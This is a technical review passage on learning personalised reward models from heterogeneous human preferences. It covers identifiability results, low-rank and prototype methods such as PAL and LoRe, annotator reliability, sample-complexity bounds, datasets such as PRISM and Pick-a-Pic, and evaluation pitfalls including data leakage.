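Comparing more pairs does not reveal how people's tastes differ if each person still gives only one anonymous answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves this for linear rewards. If half the population has reward weights β and the other half has −β, their preferences cancel and every pair splits 50–50 for any β, including zero, where everyone is indifferent.

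Uneven groups can be just as hard to detect. In the first section's example, 60% of people had one taste and 40% had the opposite taste. Suppose instead that 20% have the first taste and 80% choose at random. If p is the probability that someone with the first taste picks a given output, the two populations pick it with the same overall probability, because

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5.

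This holds for every possible pair. But the populations behave differently when people choose from all three outputs, with probabilities proportional to e^score.

| Population | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% type 1, 40% type 2 | 0.526 | 0.117 | 0.356 |
| 20% type 1, 80% choosing at random | 0.440 | 0.290 | 0.270 |

Both types rank B in the middle, so few people with either taste choose it, whereas people who choose at random pick it a third of the time. Choices from one set of three outputs are not conclusive, because a population that agreed B was worst could also produce the first row. But in that population, A would beat B in 82% of two-way comparisons, not 58%. Telling these explanations apart requires choices from varied sets of outputs.

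Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, published by Fox and colleagues in 2012, which shows when one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of reward weights. It assumes an unlimited number of people and the following conditions:

- Each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the e^score rule.
- Each person chooses from at least three outputs.
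- The outputs' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A person's weights are independent of the prompts and outputs they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.

When people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the prompts may not be independent of their values, because people with different values may raise different subjects. Real outputs also provide only a limited set of feature vectors.

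Even when the theorem applies, it identifies the mix of tastes in the population, not each person's taste. In the 60–40 population, someone who picks A is type 1 with probability 0.99, but someone who picks B is type 1 with probability 0.60, the same as before they answered.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with EM-DPO, which trains one language model per type. It combines expectation-maximisation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, the second exactly opposite to the first, and made one choice between phrases describing behaviour. The table gives accuracy in percent.

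| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The third option improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below that of models trained with known personalities. Some of the gain may have come from the additional information that a choice among three options can carry compared with a choice between two. The EM-DPO scores are somewhat optimistic because Chidambaram and colleagues used each group's evaluation data to pick the best model for that group.

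Finding types may not improve predictions much if the types mostly agree. In a second test, simulated users each answered 32 questions according to opinion polls from four countries. Average accuracy across the countries was 73.0% for a single model, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for models trained with the countries known.

### What an identifier adds

Chidambaram and colleagues say binary comparisons are insufficient regardless of dataset size, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. Two binary answers linked to the same person are enough to separate the populations in the example above. If each person chooses between A and C twice, the two answers match 96% of the time in the 60–40 population and 59% of the time in the population where 80% choose at random.

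In principle, two binary comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, if the pairs vary freely and the theorem's other conditions hold. One answer per person determines the odd moments of the distribution, such as the mean, because the logistic function minus one half is an odd function. The association between two answers from the same person determines the even moments, such as the variance. Identifying the distribution exactly requires an unlimited number of people, and estimating the higher moments accurately would need a great many.

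The two comparisons can involve different outputs. If people who choose the longer answer to one question also tend to choose the longer answer to another, the association reveals a lasting difference in taste. Methods such as LoRe and PReF use these associations to learn a basis.

Identifying one person's weights from that person's answers alone takes far more comparisons. For a reward with D features, Chidambaram and colleagues show that the pairs must differ in D independent directions. Their calculation also assumes that the person's choice probability for each pair is known, but one answer indicates it only roughly. With 4,096 features, a person would have to make thousands of comparisons.

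Information about annotators also matters when everyone must receive the same model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that this model should maximise the average reward across annotator types, but anonymous comparisons do not identify that average. It finds that even minimal information about the annotators can improve the model, and that with full feedback from each type, the learned model approaches the best one as data accumulate.

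### Why single columns have no fixed meaning

Identifiers still leave the columns of a basis undetermined, as the previous section showed with two columns. Eldagla and colleagues give the general rule. In the low-rank reward e · V · w_u, replacing V with VR and w_u with R⁻¹w_u changes nothing, for any invertible K × K matrix R:

e · (VR) · (R⁻¹w_u) = e · V · w_u.

The earlier LoRe example had two basis functions with score gaps of 1.15 and −1.05 between outputs A and B. Replacing these functions with their sum and their difference changes the gaps to 0.10 and 2.20.

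| User | Weights on the original basis | Weights on the new basis | Score gap either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.49 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, −0.2) | −0.39 |

The users seem to blend two tastes in different proportions on the original basis, while on the new one they share one taste equally and have opposite views on a second. The two descriptions fit the data equally well.

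Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1, as LoRe and PAL do, rules out many alternative sets of prototypes and weights, but usually not all. Suppose every user lies between 30% and 70% of the way from one prototype to the other. If the model is linear, moving the prototypes inwards to the 30% and 70% points and adjusting the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the prototypes only when some users lie at the extremes, and a weight of 0.75 on a prototype means little unless we know where that prototype is.

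Comparisons of users' total rewards avoid this problem. If the data vary enough, they determine whether two users rank outputs alike and what the average user's reward is. Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts requires a further choice, because adding a vector to the shared weights and subtracting the same vector from everyone's personal weights leaves every user's total reward unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues settle this by penalising both parts, which makes the shared reward proportional to the average user's reward. The penalties determine its size.

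### Opposite taste or unreliable answers?

A person who picks A over B only 62% of the time may have a weak preference and answer carefully, or have a strong preference and answer carelessly. Repeating the question doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the person will pick A at the same rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one person's choices determine only the product of their reliability and the reward gap between the options.

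Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model differences between annotators entirely as reliability. Everyone shares the reward r, but a scale s(x) varies with information x about the annotator, such as age or gender:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x) · (r(A) − r(B))).

For a reward gap of 2, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option is 0.88 at a scale of 1, 0.62 at 0.25, 0.50 at 0 and 0.12 at −1. Liu and colleagues interpret scales of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But a sincere person with the opposite taste makes exactly the choices that a scale of −1 predicts, so calling that person unreliable is an assumption.

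The data do not even determine which side is adversarial, because reversing the signs of both the reward and every scale leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling the reward and halving every scale also leaves them unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore fix part of the scale function in advance and learn only the rest. The fixed part must not be zero everywhere, and the learned part must not be able to reproduce it, or the ambiguity returns.

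The model can also treat disagreement about a single quality as unreliability. Suppose most people's reward weights are 2 for correctness and 1 for length, while one person's are 2 and −1. If outputs vary by one unit in each quality, with all combinations equally common, the best scale for this person is about 0.55, compared with 1 for everyone else. The lower scale implies that their answers are less reliable, although they are just as consistent. A second basis function would represent their taste correctly. Comparisons on which people should agree whatever their taste, such as a sensible answer against gibberish, can also help distinguish taste from carelessness.

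Liu and colleagues prove that their model's estimates of the reward and the scale approach the true values when updated alternately, given a good enough starting point and enough varied data. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards. These intervals account for limited data but assume that everyone shares one reward.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates differences between annotators from numerical ratings. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it converts a shared reward model's score r into annotator j's rating on a scale from 0 to 100:

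rating = a_j · r + b_j + error.

The slope a_j describes how strongly the annotator's ratings follow the model's scores, and the offset b_j describes how generous the annotator is overall. PEBS first fits a line to each person's ratings, then pulls its slope and offset towards the population averages. The weight on the person's own slope is

τ² / (τ² + V_j),

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between people and V_j is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V_j is 3, the weight is 0.25. A personal estimate of 20 and a population average of 10 would then give a slope of 12.5. As the person supplies more ratings, V_j falls and their own estimate gets more weight.

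On ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) from 25.52 to 23.33 points (8.58%) compared with using one line for everyone. Fitting a separate line for each person without shrinkage gave an error of 23.73. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to predict better than the shared line, while separate lines needed about twenty. PEBS still made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants.

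Most of the improvement came from adjusting users' offsets, which comparisons do not reveal because a user's offset cancels when two of their scores are compared. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%. A positive slope changes the size of the gap between two scores but never its direction, so pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%. The average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, mainly because of gains on a minority of users. Raj attributes these gains to unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in that loss too, so the slopes must be responsible.

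Raj concludes that the slope differences on PRISM mostly reflect people's values rather than random error in their ratings. The analysis makes random error unlikely, but a lasting habit of scoring only between 40 and 60 would also lower someone's slope. Raj also compared the fitted slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, gender and education. Only gender and offset were clearly associated, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation in offset. At least on PRISM, this is a problem for models that infer reliability from demographics, and a reason to record individual identifiers.

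### How many comparisons per person?

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how consistently people choose. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, whose tastes are already known. Type 1 picks the first output in each pair with probability p, and type 2 picks it with probability 1 − p. Assigning someone to the right type 95% of the time takes three answers if p is 0.9, seven if p is 0.8, fifteen if p is 0.7 and about 270 if p is 0.55.

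Learning the tastes as well takes more data. In *One for All*, Canal and colleagues (2022) studied a model in which each user has a separate ideal point and all users share a linear map that determines which outputs count as similar. Each ideal point consists of D numbers, where D is the length of the feature vector. As Chen and colleagues report the result, each user must supply a number of comparisons proportional to D, provided there are at least on the order of D² users.

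PAL's K weights per user reduce this requirement. Chen and colleagues' first theorem concerns new comparisons by seen users. It bounds the excess risk, which is how much higher the learned model's average loss is than that of the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√((D² + KD + KN) / (N · m)),

where N is the number of users and m is the number of comparisons from each. The top of the fraction roughly counts what PAL has to learn: D² numbers for the shared map, KD for the prototypes and KN for the users' weights. The bottom is the total number of comparisons.

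When N is at least on the order of D², the users together provide enough data to learn the map, and the bound simplifies to √(K/m). For a given excess risk, the number of comparisons each user needs is then proportional to the number of prototypes, K. Halving the excess risk takes four times as many comparisons.

Existing datasets are far too small for this simplification. With 768 features, D² is about 590,000. Eldagla and colleagues report that PRISM has 1,500 participants and Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, has 15,000. Dividing the numerator by N gives the number that m must exceed, which the table shows for five prototypes.

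| Features D | Users N | Shared map, D²/N | Prototypes, KD/N | User's weights, K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,500 | 393 | 2.6 | 5 | 401 |
| 768 | 15,000 | 39 | 0.3 | 5 | 45 |
| 768 | 589,824 | 1 | 0.0 | 5 | 6 |
| 4,096 | 15,000 | 1,118 | 1.4 | 5 | 1,125 |

With 768 features and 15,000 users, the total is nine times the simplified bound of five, mostly because of the shared map. Prototypes still help, since giving each user a separate ideal point would replace the 5 with 768. The formula leaves out constants, so these totals show how the requirement scales but not how many comparisons to collect.

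Chen and colleagues' second theorem covers unseen users. With the same simplifications, the bound is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m).

Here N is the number of training users and m is the number of comparisons from the new user. The first term is the error in the shared map and prototypes, and only more training users can reduce it. The second term is the error in fitting the new user's K weights, so the number of comparisons needed is again proportional to K.

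With 768 features, five prototypes and 15,000 training users, the first term is about 6.4. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound of 6.4 guarantees nothing, even before including the constants. PAL can still work at this size, because the theorem gives an upper limit and actual errors may be much smaller.

Both theorems also assume that the map is linear, which PAL's usually is not, and that the outputs' feature vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere, so that comparisons provide information about every direction equally. Text data are unlikely to meet these assumptions. For example, forty comparisons between outputs that differ only in length would reveal a person's taste for length and little else, even if K were small.

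The theorem also assumes that new users come from the same population as the training users. It measures error relative to the best PAL model with K prototypes, so a small excess risk does not guarantee good predictions for someone whose taste lies outside the prototypes' convex hull.

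## Which datasets and measures are used to test these models?

Testing a personalised reward model requires several comparisons from each user, labelled with that user's ID. Few public datasets of human choices have these, so researchers also simulate users or construct them from attribute ratings. Simulated users can supply thousands of answers, but a model's success with them, as with the artificial differences between users in PAL's tests, is not evidence that it can learn real people's tastes.

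The table lists the datasets roughly in order from the most artificial users to the most real. It gives the numbers of users and of comparisons for fitting that Xu and colleagues used for PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2, the original TL;DR and Chatbot Arena. The figures for PRISM and Community Alignment come from Eldagla and colleagues.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Source of the preferences | What it can test |
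|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 seen, 100 unseen | 45 seen, 9 unseen | Weighted scores from ten reward models | Recovery of blended tastes from few answers |
| TL;DR, length version | 10 seen, 31 unseen | At least 1,000 seen, 10 to 100 unseen | A rule that the longer or the shorter summary wins | Detection of two opposite groups |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 seen, 50 unseen | 50 seen, 10 unseen | Human ratings of five qualities, weighted at random for each user | Trade-offs between qualities |
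| RPR | Criteria in place of users | 5,800 for training in all | Verdicts on one criterion at a time | Adaptation to a stated criterion |
| TL;DR, original | 20 seen, 20 unseen | 100 or 150 seen, 50 unseen | Paid workers' choices between summaries | Differences between people doing the same job |
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 | About 150 on average | Volunteers' choices between images for their own prompts | Visual taste |
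| PRISM | 1,029 | Median of 15 held out | Participants' ratings of chatbot replies | Disagreement about values, with little data per person |
| Community Alignment | 200 | Median of 225 | Choices by participants in five countries | Disagreement, with plenty of data per person |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 seen, 19 unseen | 25 seen, 12 unseen | Visitors' choices between two chatbots' replies | Taste in everyday use |

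Pick-a-Filter and Persona, the planted tests of PAL, belong near the top.

### Simulated users

For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from leading language models of the time. They wanted all the answers to be good, so that a choice between them would depend more on taste than on quality. A simulated user rates each answer by a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models and prefers the answer with the higher total.

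The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter α sets how evenly the weights are spread. With ten reward models and α = 0.1, the sum of a user's squared weights averages 0.55, close to the 0.5 that results from splitting the weight equally between two reward models. At α = 0.01 it averages 0.92, so nearly every user has almost all their weight on a single reward model. A large α gives everyone similar weights and therefore similar tastes.

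LoRe and PAL also describe each user by non-negative weights that sum to 1, so these simulated users suit them unusually well. The simulated users never contradict themselves. Zollo and colleagues offer them as a difficult setting for developing methods, and don't claim that they closely resemble people.

A common alternative is persona prompting, in which a model judges answers on behalf of a described person, such as someone of a given age and profession. It tends to produce users who are too alike. When Zollo and colleagues had a reward model score answers for 500 personas, one answer won a majority of votes on nearly 90% of prompts. Among their own simulated users, this happened on about half of prompts.

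*PRISM-X* (2026) uses GPT-4o to simulate real, individual PRISM participants, based on each person's demographics and self-written description of their values. In one condition, GPT-4o ranks the four conversations that the participant had. In the other, it holds its own conversations with the four models before ranking them. Because the participant ranked the same models, the researchers can check each simulation against the person it imitates.

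Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the length version of TL;DR, a much simpler dataset prepared by another group. It keeps the identifiers of the ten most active workers in the original dataset but replaces their choices, so that a majority always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter. To test PAL on unseen users, Chen and colleagues relabelled the choices of another 31 workers in the same way, with 70% preferring longer summaries.

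Papers use the name "TL;DR" for both the length version and the version with the workers' real choices, but results on the two are not comparable. PAL-Large, built on the small language model OPT-350M, scored 92.8% for seen users on the length version, while no method that Xu and colleagues tested on the workers' real choices scored above 71%.

### Users assembled from attribute ratings

In HelpSteer2, human annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Xu and colleagues gave each simulated user a random set of weights on these five ratings. Suppose answer A has 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, while answer B has 2 for correctness and 4 for verbosity. A user who puts 0.8 of the weight on correctness and 0.2 on verbosity scores A at 3.4 and B at 2.4, so prefers A. If the weights are swapped, A scores 1.6 and B scores 3.6, so the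 user prefers B.

People gave the ratings, but the trade-offs between them are simulated. The weights also can't be negative, so a simulated user can ignore verbosity but can't dislike it, although some real annotators do.

Shen and colleagues treat each attribute in HelpSteer2 and RPR as a user, and omit a comparison when an attribute's ratings of two responses are equal. They also removed from the training data every pair on which all the attributes agreed, which left 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. As a result, the training data contain more disagreement than the original ratings. They also lack the pairs from which a single model could most easily learn what all the criteria have in common, which may help explain why the single head trained on RPR did so badly.

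### Real people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a survey of the person's background and stated preferences. The dataset focuses on controversial and value-laden subjects, where disagreement is likely.

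PRISM has few comparisons per person, so if personalisation fails there, scarce data may be the reason. Community Alignment is a useful second test because its more active contributors each supply far more comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language data from people with at least 50 comparisons, then sampled 200 of those people to reduce computation.

Chatbot Arena has many visitors, but few vote often. After removing ties, Xu and colleagues kept only the 38 people who had at least 25 comparisons for training. They supplied 571 test comparisons, or about 15 each. An accuracy of 80% on the 19 unseen users therefore has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Frequent voters may also differ from the newcomers the method would have to serve.

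For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media to use a free image-generation app. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgments. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that the second public version, Pick-a-Pic v2, contains 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

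### Splits, leakage and label budgets

The simplest split holds out comparisons at random, but the same output can then appear in both training and test data. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning image stays on screen for the next comparison. In PRISM, one turn of a conversation can pair a chosen reply with several rejected ones. A trained model can memorise which outputs tend to win, which gives it an unfair advantage over an untrained baseline.

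Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns on Community Alignment. For their simulated users, who all judged the same answers, they held out whole prompts with every answer to them. A thorough test splits the data by prompt, to check whether a user's weights carry over to new questions, and also by user, to check whether the shared parts carry over to new people.

A train-test split that works for a single shared model may be useless for testing personalisation. Kirstain and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and kept one comparison per prompt for validation or testing. This stops heavy users from dominating the test, but it leaves too little data to measure a model's accuracy for any one user. In Pick-a-Pic v1, the first public version, Chen and colleagues found that only 468 of 4,223 users had comparisons in both the training and test data.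 *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) avoids the problem by taking the 631 users with the most comparisons and holding out 50 comparisons from each for testing.

Leakage can also occur between versions of a dataset. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues released, was trained on Pick-a-Pic v1. Chen and colleagues found that 10,587 of the 18,391 untied test pairs in v2 overlap with v1's training and validation data. The table shows how much this overlap matters.

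| Model | Accuracy on the 7,804 clean pairs | Accuracy on the 10,587 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, not trained on Pick-a-Pic | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| PickScore, trained on v1 | 68.0% | 74.2% |

The overlapping pairs are harder for CLIP-H, the image-and-text model PickScore started from, yet PickScore does better on them. The leak may therefore have raised its accuracy on those pairs by about ten points, more than the observed six-point gap.

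Formatting can leak the answer too. Eldagla and colleagues traced the bug in LoRe's released code to how it stored replies: the chosen reply was plain text, but the rejected one was a programming list. The backbone therefore received the rejected reply with extra brackets and quotation marks, and a model could distinguish the replies by punctuation. When they formatted both replies identically, test accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. An accuracy of 98% on real people's choices should itself raise suspicion, because people often contradict their own earlier answers.

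Each unseen user's comparisons are also split into a small support set, which the method uses to fit that user's weights, and a test set. The size of the support set is the label budget. Xu and colleagues allowed 9 comparisons on PersonalLLM, 12 on Chatbot Arena and 50 on TL;DR, so the TL;DR results assume that a new user will answer far more questions. A larger budget doesn't always help much. On HelpSteer2 with sharply different simulated users, raising the budget from 10 to 50 comparisons improved their own method only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

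### Pooled accuracy and the average over users

Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of one user's 90 test comparisons and 40% of another user's 10. It gets 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 comparisons right, so its pooled accuracy is 76%. Its average accuracy over users is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%.

Pooled accuracy estimates how often the model will be right if people keep using it at the same rates. The average over users gives everyone equal weight, so it reveals the second person's poor result. It is also noisier when some users have few comparisons. In this example, its standard error is about 8 points, compared with 4 for pooled accuracy. Neither measure shows how many people the model serves badly, so a report should also include the spread across users.

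Methods cannot be compared when some are scored by pooled accuracy and others by accuracy averaged over users. Xu and colleagues' Chatbot Arena results mix the two, with pooled accuracies for VPL and PAL and averages over users for the other methods. VPL's accuracy also excludes 16 of the 571 test comparisons because they were too long for it.

Ties also complicate accuracy. Kirstain and colleagues gave a model half a point when the user declared a tie or the model predicted one, but not both. A model that always predicts a tie therefore scores at least 50%, and more if users declared any ties. Their random baseline scored 56.8%, so PickScore's 70.5% on this measure was about 14 points above chance.

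### How much personalisation could add

The possible gain from personalisation depends on how often people disagree. If two equally large groups disagree on 20% of pairs and everyone answers consistently, a single model can agree with both groups on the other 80% but with only one group on each disputed pair. Its best accuracy is therefore 80% + 10% = 90%. A perfect personalised model would reach 100%, so personalisation can add at most 10 points. If the groups are split 70 to 30, the best single model follows the larger group and reaches 94%, so personalisation can add at most 6 points.

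The highest accuracy a single model can reach is the average share of users on the majority side of each pair. In the length version of TL;DR, the two groups of users disagree about every pair. Since 70% of unseen users prefer longer summaries and each user contributes the same number of comparisons, a single model can reach only 70%. Personalisation can therefore add up to 30 percentage points, far more than it is likely to add with real people's preferences.

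Inconsistent answers lower the highest accuracy a model can reach. If each person in the two equal groups answers against their own preference one time in five, even a model that predicts those preferences perfectly matches only 80% of the answers. The best single model for everyone matches 74%, because it matches 80% of the answers on agreed pairs and half on disputed ones. The possible gain from personalizing the model falls from 10 percentage points to 6.

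Even on PersonalLLM, a dataset designed to contain varied tastes, personalised methods have limited room to improve on a single model. Single models scored 89.0% and 90.5% for unseen users in the tests described earlier, so no personalised method could have beaten them by more than about 11 points. Part of that gap may also come from the single models' failure to learn preferences that all users share.

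### Rubrics, and why PAL used one prototype on Pick-a-Pic

When annotators follow a rubric that rewards summaries for covering the most important points, one who likes brevity and one who likes detail should both choose the fuller summary. Their tastes affect the data only where the rubric leaves room for judgment. Suppose two groups of equal size would disagree on 20% of pairs without a rubric, and the rubric resolves three quarters of those disagreements. They then disagree on 5% of pairs, and the most that personalisation can add to accuracy falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

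Monitoring annotators can have a similar effect if it removes people whose answers are unusual but sincere. Chen and colleagues suggest that existing datasets may contain little disagreement because of both practices and because a few users often supply a large share of the data. They argue that this lack of disagreement is why PAL could match or beat PickScore on Pick-a-Pic with only one prototype.

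Chen and colleagues set K to 1 in advance because they expected the labels to be uniform, so their experiment shows only that a single shared taste predicts well, not that one prototype was enough. The rubric explanation also fits Pick-a-Pic poorly, because Kirstain and colleagues describe no rubric and their volunteers wrote their own prompts and judged the resulting images.

The 94% agreement between users who judged the same training pair is better evidence. If a share m of users is in the minority on a pair, two randomly chosen users disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which lies between m and 2m. A disagreement rate of 6% therefore means an average minority share of 3% to 6%, and personalisation could raise accuracy on those pairs by no more than that share.

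But the repeated pairs may be unusually easy. In a separate test, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict users' choices, and they scored only 68.0% on the measure that counts ties. These judges didn't know what the user had hoped to see, which the prompt may leave out. Low accuracy on Pick-a-Pic may therefore reflect unstated intentions more than lasting differences in taste.

### Four baselines

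A gain over an existing reward model is not yet evidence of personalisation, because the new model may simply have learned what everyone in the dataset likes. A convincing test scores the same held-out comparisons in four ways:

- with the backbone's original reward head
- with one head refitted to everyone's comparisons
- with weights fitted to a different, randomly chosen user
- with the user's own weights.

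Eldagla and colleagues used these baselines. On one split of their 60 simulated users, the original head scored 48.0%, a single refitted head 52.2%, another user's weights 57.7% and the user's own weights 91.1%. The tastes planted in the simulated users scored 100%. The gain here clearly comes from fitting the individual user, since neither fitting the dataset nor using another user's weights helps much.

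If the four scores were instead 60%, 66%, 66% and 66%, a paper that reported only the first and last could claim a six-point gain from personalisation, even though all of it came from refitting one shared head to everyone's data.

Another user's weights are a useful control because they come from the same fitting procedure and have the same flexibility. In the example of two equal groups that disagree on 20% of pairs, a user's own weights score 100% and another user's score 90% on average. The 90% is the average of 100% when both users belong to the same group and 80% when they don't. If a user's own weights beat another user's but not the refitted head, they capture something specific to that user, but estimation errors reduce accuracy at least as much as this information improves it.

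All four baselines must use the same features, or the comparison will also measure differences between their backbones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the single head, LoRe and MRM all used frozen features from an eight-billion-parameter reward model, while VPL and PAL kept the much smaller backbones from their released code, GPT-2 and OPT-350M. On the original TL;DR dataset, PAL scored 56.4% for unseen users and the single head scored 64.3%, but because their backbones differ, we can't tell from this gap whether using prototypes is worse than assuming one shared taste.

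## Can a small head on frozen features match a large reward model?

A small head can match a large reward model if the backbone's vectors already contain what people are judging, but it does much worse if they don't. On Pick-a-Pic, PAL's head on frozen features did about as well as PickScore, which has 156 times as many trained parameters. On Reddit summaries, PAL scored 13 points lower with the backbone frozen.

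### Three meanings of "small"

A reward model can be small in how many parameters are trained, how many are used to score an output, or how much preference data it needs. Freezing the backbone guarantees only that few parameters are trained.

For example, a basis of two linear heads on 4,096 features has 8,192 shared parameters, plus two weights per user. Scoring a new answer still requires running the whole backbone. If the backbone has eight billion parameters and the answer has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), this takes about 8 trillion arithmetic operations, while the two heads take about 16,000.

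Freezing the backbone saves compute when the same answers are scored many times. At 16 bits per number, each answer's vector takes about 8 kB, so a million answers fit in about 8 GB. Once these vectors are stored, the heads can score every answer for any number of users without running the backbone again. This helps when fitting weights for new users or comparing methods on a fixed test set. It doesn't help with an answer a language model has just written, unless that model is the backbone and has therefore already computed the vector.

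In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing time a small head saves. (Embeddings are what this report calls features.) With the features already computed, training a three-layer head on 10,000 comparisons and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor. Sun and colleagues estimate that scoring 500 answers to each of 12,000 prompts with a two-billion-parameter reward model would take over 100 hours of graphics-processor time. With stored features, a head scores a million answers in about a minute.

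The number of trained parameters doesn't show whether the features changed. The Gemma 2B run used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 parameters instead of 4.2 million. LoRA can therefore adapt the features to the preference data while training about as few parameters as there are in PAL's head, which uses frozen features.

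The third meaning, needing little data, depends partly on which comparisons people are asked to make. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight rules for choosing comparisons, and two rules from classical experimental design did best across two datasets and three language models. Their preferred rule uses the same kind of matrix as PReF, the sum of p(1 − p) · d dᵀ, and selects the batch of comparisons that gives it the largest determinant. Suppose three candidate pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first two pairs give a determinant of 0, because neither provides any information about the second feature. The first and third give 0.0625, so the rule picks those. A rule that picks the most uncertain pairs would score both batches equally, because every pair has the same probability.

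### Pick-a-Pic: level with a fully trained model

PAL's Pick-a-Pic experiment used one prototype, so it tests frozen features but not personalisation. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. The last column excludes the leaked test pairs in version 2.

| Model | Trained parameters | Preference data | Version 1 | Version 2, clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, unchanged | 0 | None | 59.2 | 62.6 |
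| PickScore | 986 million | Version 1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| PAL-B on frozen CLIP-H | 6.3 million | Version 1 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| PAL-B on frozen CLIP-H | 6.3 million | Version 2 | not reported | 70.5 |

With the same training data, PAL-B was 0.7 points less accurate than PickScore on version 1 and 2.0 points more accurate on the clean pairs of version 2. Each accuracy on the clean pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so PAL-B's lead there is probably real. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B on a single consumer graphics card, while PickScore's training used eight data-centre cards.

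PAL-B is small here only in its number of trained parameters. It runs all 986 million parameters of CLIP-H and then its own 6.3 million, so scoring a new image takes slightly more compute than with PickScore. Its training also used hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

CLIP-H suits this task unusually well. Its developers trained it so that the vectors for an image and its caption have a large inner product. PAL-B with one prototype also uses an inner product between image and text vectors, but adds a small network after each encoder. Pick-a-Pic users probably judge images largely by how well they fit the prompt, which CLIP's vectors already represent.

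The small head can still memorise its training data, so freezing the backbone does not protect against leakage. PAL-B scored 79.3% on the overlapping pairs when trained on version 1, compared with 68.7% when trained on version 2.

### Reddit summaries: when the features lack length

In the length version of TL;DR, each simulated user always prefers either the longer or the shorter summary. The table compares PAL with DPO and personalised DPO (P-DPO), which also learns about individual users. One version of P-DPO models each user separately, and the other sorts users into five clusters. PAL used two prototypes and ten comparisons from each unseen user.

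| Model | Backbone | Seen users, % | Unseen users, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-A | OPT-350M, frozen | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| PAL-B | OPT-350M, frozen | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL-A | OPT-350M, trained | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| PAL-B | OPT-350M, trained | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| DPO | 6.7 billion parameters, trained | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, individual | 6.7 billion parameters, trained | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion parameters, trained | 91.1 | 54.6 |

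PAL's headline result comes from the version with a trained backbone, which beats P-DPO by 1.7 points on seen users and about 36 points on unseen ones. The *PAL* paper's abstract attributes this result to a model with 100 times fewer parameters, but this version trains 352 million parameters, about 19 times fewer than P-DPO.

The scores on unseen users also come from two different tasks. P-DPO treats all these users alike, while PAL had ten answers from each. A fairer reference for PAL is the 70% that a single model could reach by always choosing the longer summary. Frozen PAL-B beat that by less than five points. With 100 comparisons per user instead of ten, it reached 77.8%.

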